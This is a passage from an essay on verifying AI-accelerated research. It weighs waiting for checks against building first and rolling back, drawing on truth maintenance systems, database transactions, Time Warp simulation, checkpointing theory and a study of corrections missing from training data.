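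Recording existing checks would avoid duplicated work, but many of those checks are probably shallow, and expensive replications would still need people with time and money. NeurIPS, the main machine learning conference, already used more than 20,000 reviewers in 2025 for the 21,575 papers submitted to its main track. That was more than twice as many papers as in 2020.

### The costs of waiting

Holding results back can push researchers toward work that is quick to check. Suppose a laboratory has 80 hours of checking time a week, enough to clear either 80 benchmark scores at an hour each or four replications at 20 hours each. If it rewards researchers for each cleared result, they will mostly produce benchmark scores. This would seriously distort alignment research, because the safety of an advanced system is among the hardest things to check.

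There is some indirect evidence of such a bias. After earlier attempts ran into trouble, Trehan and Chopra chose a project for its feasibility rather than its novelty, and it succeeded. However, they were looking for work that was easy to carry out rather than easy to check. Ding and colleagues cite a critique that lists biased problem selection among the reasons current agents are unsuited to autonomous discovery.

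A laboratory can limit the bias by reserving some capacity for difficult questions. If it spent half of the 80 hours on replications, it could complete two of them and still check 40 benchmark scores. The community layer's score also favours valuable and neglected work, but because the score is divided by cost, a high-cost check needs a large expected benefit to rank well.

Another reply to concerns about gates is that checking capacity can grow. *Intuition to Evidence* (2025) reports an experiment with more than 200 engineers in which an AI assistant shortened the average code review by 23%. If every check in the invented laboratory became 23% shorter, its capacity would rise from 80 to about 104 checks a day. That would be just enough to handle 100 results a day, and results would clear in a quarter of a day on average. But shorter reviews may be less careful, and a 4% increase in output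 would use up the spare capacity.

Automating some checks completely helps more. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) gives a formula for the share of results that can be checked:

m + (1 − m) × (human capacity ÷ human workload)

Here m is the share of checking that machines can do at any scale. If m is 20% and people can do half of the rest, the share that gets checked is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60%. If output then doubles without new staff, that share falls to 40%, and it approaches 20% as output keeps growing.

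Celik and Al-Hashimi argue that more capable AI models can help with verification but can also add to the workload, by producing more interconnected material to verify or by taking researchers into fields they know less well. In a survey cited in *The Verification Bottleneck* (2026), 46% of scientists who reported saving time with AI spent more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output. This checking is useful, but it mostly covers their own results rather than those of others.

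The remaining drawback of holding results back is the delay, and a simple comparison shows when it is worthwhile. Suppose a check takes seven days and 5% of results are wrong. A team that builds immediately loses up to seven days of work if the result is wrong, which averages to at most 0.35 days per result. A team that waits and does nothing else loses seven days every time. If wasted work were the only harm, building immediately would be far better.

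A gate makes more sense if errors are expensive to undo. Let c be the number of extra days needed to find and repair everything that a wrong result has affected. For a team that would otherwise be idle, waiting is better only if

0.05 × (7 + c) > 7

so c has to be more than 133 days. But most teams have other things to do. If switching to another project while they wait costs them only a tenth of their productive time, the right-hand side falls from 7 to 0.7, and waiting is better once c exceeds seven days.

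Holding results back until they are checked suits a laboratory that has other projects to work on during the wait and whose results would be hard to withdraw. For example, a week's wait is worthwhile before a team trains a model on texts that a probe has selected, because the probe's errors would end up in the model's weights. When a team only wants to try a new method and can easily rerun the experiment, it is usually better to start at once and roll back the work if the check fails.

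## Pipelines that build first and undo errors later

A team that builds on a result before the check has finished needs a way to find all the work that depends on that result if the check fails. Human scientists mostly trace citations, and their corrections reach only part of the dependent work. Some computing systems can identify exactly what depends on a result because they record each dependency as it arises.

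### Recording what each result rests on

Jon Doyle's 1979 truth maintenance system stores every conclusion of a reasoning program with the reasons for it, and marks each conclusion as "in" (believed) or "out". When the program retracts a premise, the system follows the stored reasons and marks every conclusion with no other support as "out".

*An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) labels each conclusion with the sets of basic assumptions under which it holds. A lookup then shows whether a failed assumption affects a given conclusion. The database can contain contradictions because each affects only the conclusions that rest on the conflicting assumptions.

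De Kleer illustrates the savings with a puzzle that has three two-way choices and slow calculations. Trying every combination takes 24 of these calculations. A program that returns to the most recent choice after each failure does 14, and it could easily avoid eight of those, mostly by recording which choices caused a failure and what it has already worked out.

To illustrate the labels with the probe example, let p be the assumption that the probe detects deception, m that the first team measured the probe's accuracy correctly, f that the second team ran the filter correctly, and t that the third team trained its model correctly. Suppose the third team ran an extra test on questions with known answers, and let q be the assumption that this test is good evidence of honesty.

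| Claim | Label | If p fails |
|---|---|---|
| The probe scored well on its own test set | {m} | Stands |
| The filtered texts contain no deception | {p, f} | Loses its support |
| Training on the filtered texts made the model honest | {p, f, t} | Loses its support |
| The model is honest | {p, f, t} or {q} | Stands, because of the extra test |

When the fourth team finds that the probe fails on fresh transcripts, the system records that p conflicts with the assumption that those transcripts contain real lies, but it does not choose which to reject. If researchers reject p, they can immediately find the claims that depend on it. If the transcripts later turn out to be faulty, researchers can restore those claims without deriving them again.

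The labels can become very long, because a result that relies on ten claims, each with two independent sources of support, can hold under 1,024 different combinations of assumptions. A laboratory might therefore record only the direct links and trace them when a check fails, as Doyle's system does.

### Using a result before it is final

Databases face a similar problem when many programs change shared data at once. A transaction is a group of changes that the database either completes together or cancels together, and it commits when its changes become permanent. If one transaction reads a value from another that has not committed, and the other then fails, the database has to cancel both, along with any transaction that read from either. Database engineers call this a cascading abort.

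The system can always carry out such a cascade if no transaction commits before the ones it has read from. Engineers call a schedule that follows this rule recoverable. A stricter rule forbids reading uncommitted values, which prevents cascades but makes transactions wait until the values they need are committed.

A recoverable schedule for research would let the second team use the probe in January, but its result and the third team's would stay provisional until the probe had passed an independent test. Both results could still be wrong for a year, but nobody would treat them as settled.

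Some simulation programs go further and automatically redo the affected work. *Virtual time* (Jefferson, 1985) describes one such system, called Time Warp, which splits a simulation across many processors without making them wait for one another. Each part of the simulation has its own clock and works ahead on the messages it has received. When a message arrives late, the system redoes the work that the message affects.

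1. The part that receives the message returns to a state saved before the message's time.
2. It sends an antimessage for every message it should not have sent. An antimessage cancels the matching message if the recipient has not yet processed it.
3. If the recipient has already processed the original, it rolls back as well and sends antimessages of its own.
4. The parts then run forward again from their restored states.

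The system also tracks global virtual time, the earliest point to which any part might still have to return. Nothing before that point can change, so the system can delete older saved states. It must hold output that it cannot take back, such as a printed page, until global virtual time has passed the output's own virtual time.

Rolling back everything at once can waste work, because the second run may produce the same messages as the first. *Distributed Simulation and the Time Warp Operating System* describes how matching messages and antimessages cancel when part of the simulation runs forward again, which leaves only the changed messages to withdraw. This approach is called lazy cancellation, and West (1988) says it improves Time Warp's speed more than any other optimisation. A laboratory could do the same by rerunning the filter with a corrected probe before withdrawing the trained model.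 If the new probe selected nearly the same texts, retraining might be unnecessary.

### How often to check

A team that can roll back still has to decide how often to check. Checking more often takes time away from other work but limits how much of it an error can spoil. The best interval depends partly on whether errors go unnoticed, like the flaw in the probe, or are obvious right away, like a program crash.

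Suppose that a team works for W hours, then spends V hours checking its work and saving a copy. Silent errors occur at a rate of r per hour. The check adds V/W hours for each hour of work. The chance of an error in a period is about rW, and the team then loses all W hours because nothing reveals the error before the check. This loss averages rW² hours per period, or rW for each hour of work. The total overhead is therefore about

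V/W + rW

A longer period reduces the first term and increases the second. The sum is smallest when the two are equal, at

W = √(V/r)

and the overhead is then 2√(Vr). If a check takes one hour and an error occurs every 400 hours, the best period is 20 hours. The team spends about 5% extra on checks and 5% on repeated work, for a total of 10%.

*Optimal resilience patterns to cope with fail-stop and silent errors* (Benoit, Cavelan and colleagues, 2017) derives the same formula for supercomputers, in which cosmic radiation, for example, can corrupt a number without stopping the program. A crash loses less work than a silent error because it is noticed immediately, on average halfway through a period. With the same rates, the best period for crashes would be 28 hours and the overhead about 7%.

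The formula assumes that errors occur at random at a constant rate, that every check finds any error present, and that the average time between errors is long compared with the time needed to check and recover. It also ignores the time to restore the saved copy. These approximations have little effect on the example. If restoring the copy takes no time, counting repeated failures and repeated checks raises the overhead only to about 10.4%.

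The exact interval matters little. Checking every 10 hours and checking every 40 hours both give an overhead of 12.5%, so a laboratory can choose a reasonably good interval from a rough estimate of its error rate.

Automation raises the overhead if it speeds up building but not checking. If AI makes building ten times faster, with the same number of errors in each piece of work, an error occurs every 40 hours. If a check still takes one hour, the best period between checks falls to about six hours and the overhead rises to roughly a third. If checking also becomes ten times faster, the overhead stays at 10%. As with the lag ratio, only the relative speed of building and checking matters.

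Quicker checks between saved copies can reduce the work lost to an error. Aupy, Benoit and colleagues (2013), in *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing*, consider k evenly spaced checks for each saved copy. An error then wastes, on average, (k + 1)/(2k) of the period's work: all of it for one check, three quarters for two, and never less than half. The extra checks are worthwhile only if they take less time than they save.

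Aupy and colleagues also analyse errors detected after a delay. If the operators keep every saved copy and can tell which ones predate the error, the delay makes each error waste more computing time but does not change the best interval between saves. The result is different if they keep only a few copies.

In one example, an error occurs on a supercomputer about every nine hours and is detected 17.5 minutes later on average. The operators run a job with ten days of work and keep the last three saved copies. If they save about every 100 minutes, the chance that they will at some point have no clean copy left is 1 in 2,617. Making saving and recovery ten times faster shortens the most efficient interval to less than 35 minutes, but raises that risk to one in two because the three copies cover a much shorter time. To reduce the risk to 1 in 10,000 with the faster system, the operators would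 have to wait about 111 minutes between saves, which increases the wasted time from under 10% to 15%.

A laboratory that speeds up its research but keeps only the latest few versions of its datasets and models could run into the same problem. It needs to keep copies from before its slowest check began, even when new versions arrive every hour.

The assumption that checks catch every error is the least realistic. Benoit, Herault and colleagues (2025), in *Partial Detectors Versus Replication To Cope With Silent Errors*, say that perfect detectors are very difficult, if not impossible, to design. They study errors that grow until they are large enough to detect, at most D steps after they occur. Their simplest solution is to keep two saved copies and run D − 1 steps between checks. If a check fails, the program returns to the older copy, because the newer one may contain an error that was too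 small to detect when the program saved it.

This works only because every error eventually becomes visible. Rerunning the team's own test would never reveal the probe's flaw. The general alternative is to repeat each piece of work until two results agree, but this assumes that two errors never produce the same wrong result, and copies of one AI model could easily make the same mistake.

### Records for science

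Formats for some of the records that research would need already exist, and *AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer* mentions several. A nanopublication stores a single claim with its source in a form that software can read, and a micropublication also includes evidence and arguments. RO-Crate packages research materials together with information about them. PaperTrail, from 2026, links claims in AI answers about papers to the evidence for them. The system the paper proposes would also link each check to later corrections and retractions. The existing formats show that it is possible to write and exchange such records, but the proposed system as a whole is untested.

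Automated research produces some of these records as it runs. Kong and colleagues warn that early errors can grow when AI systems produce plausible output without preserving evidence of where it came from. Chen's EviBound keeps some of this evidence, but Chen did not test whether it could be used to withdraw a claim later. NVIDIA's Agora kept links between contributions, but no verification failed during the run, so the run did not test withdrawal either.

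Automatic retraction alerts have a more limited purpose. The reference manager Zotero, for example, checks a user's library against the Retraction Watch database and warns about any matches. Like a notice on the retracted paper itself, the warning does not reach someone who has only a later paper that depends on the retracted one.

The data needed for such alerts is already quite complete. In *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026), Gracia looked up 397 papers that journals had retracted at least two years earlier. The open index OpenAlex correctly marked 392 of them as retracted, but 212 of the 397 (53%) had at least one citation from a year or more after the retraction. Many of these citations may not have relied on the retracted result, but marking a paper as retracted in a database evidently does not stop people from citing it.

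### Corrected errors in AI training data

Gracia's main question was whether corrections reach the text that developers use to train language models. The study, published in October 2026, searched public training datasets for three kinds of official correction: corrections to European Union laws, verified corrections to internet standards, and retractions of scientific papers.

One legal dataset still contained the uncorrected text for 1,989 of the 2,082 corrections that the search could test (95.5%). In a random sample of 100 corrections, 46 changed the meaning, a number, a cross-reference, the responsible authority or the scope of a rule. Scope is the most debatable of these categories, and excluding it leaves 20 corrections. For example, the French text of one directive required certain records to be kept for at least one year instead of two.

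A dataset of scientific papers contained an estimated 12,200 retracted papers, about one third of those searched for. In a sample of 145, 79% had no mention of the retraction anywhere in the dataset. In large web datasets, Gracia found copies of at least 124 legal errors and at least 60 errors from internet standards, but these counts do not show how common such errors are.

Six of the study's controls failed, which affects some results more than others.

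| Measurement | Failed control | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the legal dataset | 24 of 30 test cases correct | Gracia changed the search rule and tested it on a new sample, with 30 of 30 correct |
| How widely errors circulate on the web | Failed twice | He abandoned the rate and counted confirmed copies instead |
| Retracted papers in the science dataset | 25 of 30 correct | He kept the rule and measured its accuracy on new cases, with 145 of 150 correct |
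| Later citations within the science dataset | 19 of 30 correct | He switched to OpenAlex |
| How later papers used the retracted work | 24 of 32 citations confirmed, with 28 needed | He reported only individual cases |

The 95.5% figure depends on a rule that Gracia changed after seeing it fail, although the new sample supports the revised rule. The fourth failure is particularly relevant to rollback because only 3 of the 3,001 papers checked in the science dataset still had a reference section. Anyone who trains on this dataset gets the papers' claims without most of the links needed to trace an error.

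Gracia also asked five language models 59 questions about serious corrections. In 57% of answers, the model gave neither the wrong version nor the corrected one. Of the 127 answers that matched one version, 57 (45%) gave the wrong one. The uncertainty range for that 45% is wide (31% to 60%), and Gracia asked no comparison questions about passages that had never needed correction.

This does not show that the models inherited their errors from the datasets. Gracia compared a model trained on legal text with its base model, expecting the legal model to prefer the uncorrected versions more often. The legal model preferred them in 53.0% of cases and the base model in 54.6%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

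In the last experiment, when the models saw both versions without labels, they chose the corrected one 53% of the time, little better than chance. When each version had a date and a label identifying it as the original or the correction, the four larger models chose correctly 99% to 100% of the time. The test was easy because the label practically gave the answer, and the labels were in the question rather than in training data. The result still suggests that a correction notice is useful to an AI system that can look it up while working.

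The study has other limitations. A single AI model, Claude, made all the classifications and judgements, and a law student reviewed only selected examples. Gracia also co-founded a company that develops the measuring tool. He published the data and readings, so others can check them.

### When undoing fails

A rollback can withdraw dependent work only if somebody has recorded the dependency. If a pipeline records 90% of these links, it can trace a chain of three links to the end 73% of the time, but a chain of ten only 35% of the time. Software can log every file an agent opens, but not which of the agent's assumptions came from its training.

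A wrong result can influence later work without leading to any claim that has to be withdrawn. De Kleer warns about reasoning programs that use recorded beliefs to decide what to do next without recording the decision. Researchers make similar decisions when they drop a project because an earlier paper reported a negative result. If that paper is wrong, there is no later claim to correct, and someone has to remember the dropped project for it to be reconsidered.

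Logging everything that agents read creates the opposite problem. Suppose the log links each result to five later papers, but only one of them depends on it. Tracing every link for three steps leads to 155 papers, of which only three need withdrawal. A laboratory would need to ask its agents which inputs their conclusions relied on, and occasionally test their answers by removing an input and rerunning the work.

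Cascades can also set a team back more than waiting would have. In the earlier comparison, a team with other projects to work on did better to wait if an error would take more than seven extra days to repair. Eight dependent results that each take a day to redo would exceed that limit, and a popular result can gain that many very quickly.

False alarms cause sound work to be withdrawn. Suppose that 5% of results are wrong and that a check catches all of them but also rejects 2% of sound results. Out of 1,000 results, 69 fail the check and 19 of those are sound, so more than a quarter of the withdrawals are unnecessary. Benoit, Herault and colleagues mention a proof that, when each period ends with a perfect check, adding imperfect checks that raise false alarms is never worthwhile. Research has no perfect final check, but the proof is a reason to confirm a failure before withdrawing everything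 that rests on the result.

The most serious limit is that some uses cannot be undone. *Virtual Time* explains that a rollback has to reverse the side effects of a mistaken message as well as the message itself. A developer can delete a model trained on badly filtered texts, but it cannot reverse decisions that customers have already made with the model's help, or reliably recall the model's weights after publishing them.

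Training a successor lies in between. If the third team's model writes training data for a new model, the developer can still discard both models, as long as it has kept an earlier version and a record of the data. Once the new model has helped design experiments, review code and train further models, tracing its influence may be impossible in practice.

Time Warp's solution for irreversible output also makes sense for research. A laboratory could let unchecked results circulate internally but require a check on everything a result depends on before anyone uses it to deploy a system or train a successor. This is still a gate, but it delays only the last step. It protects less well than in Time Warp, though, because research never reaches a point where a result is certain not to change.

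### Choosing between waiting and undoing

The choice should depend on how someone plans to use a result as well as on the result itself. If a laboratory cannot reverse the use, or cannot trace what will follow from it, it should wait. Otherwise it should wait only if

chance that the check fails × cost of undoing the work > cost of waiting

Errors that the check misses do not affect the choice of whether to build before checking, because they get through either way. Undoing the work involves finding the affected results, redoing them, and keeping old copies long enough.

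With the earlier figures, the probe has a 5% chance of failing its check, and a team that waits for the result loses 0.7 days of work. If the second team needs one day to filter its texts again, its expected loss from starting early is 0.05 days, so it should start early. If the third team needs 30 days to retrain its model, its expected loss is 1.5 days, so it should wait.

A pipeline can switch between building ahead and waiting for checks as conditions change. Jefferson and Barnes (2017) describe a simulator that works ahead by default but waits whenever it has timely information about which events are safe to process. A laboratory could let teams filter texts and run cheap experiments with the unchecked probe, then delay the expensive training run if the check is due within a few days. The laboratory would always wait for the check before using the trained model as a research assistant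 whose influence it could not trace.
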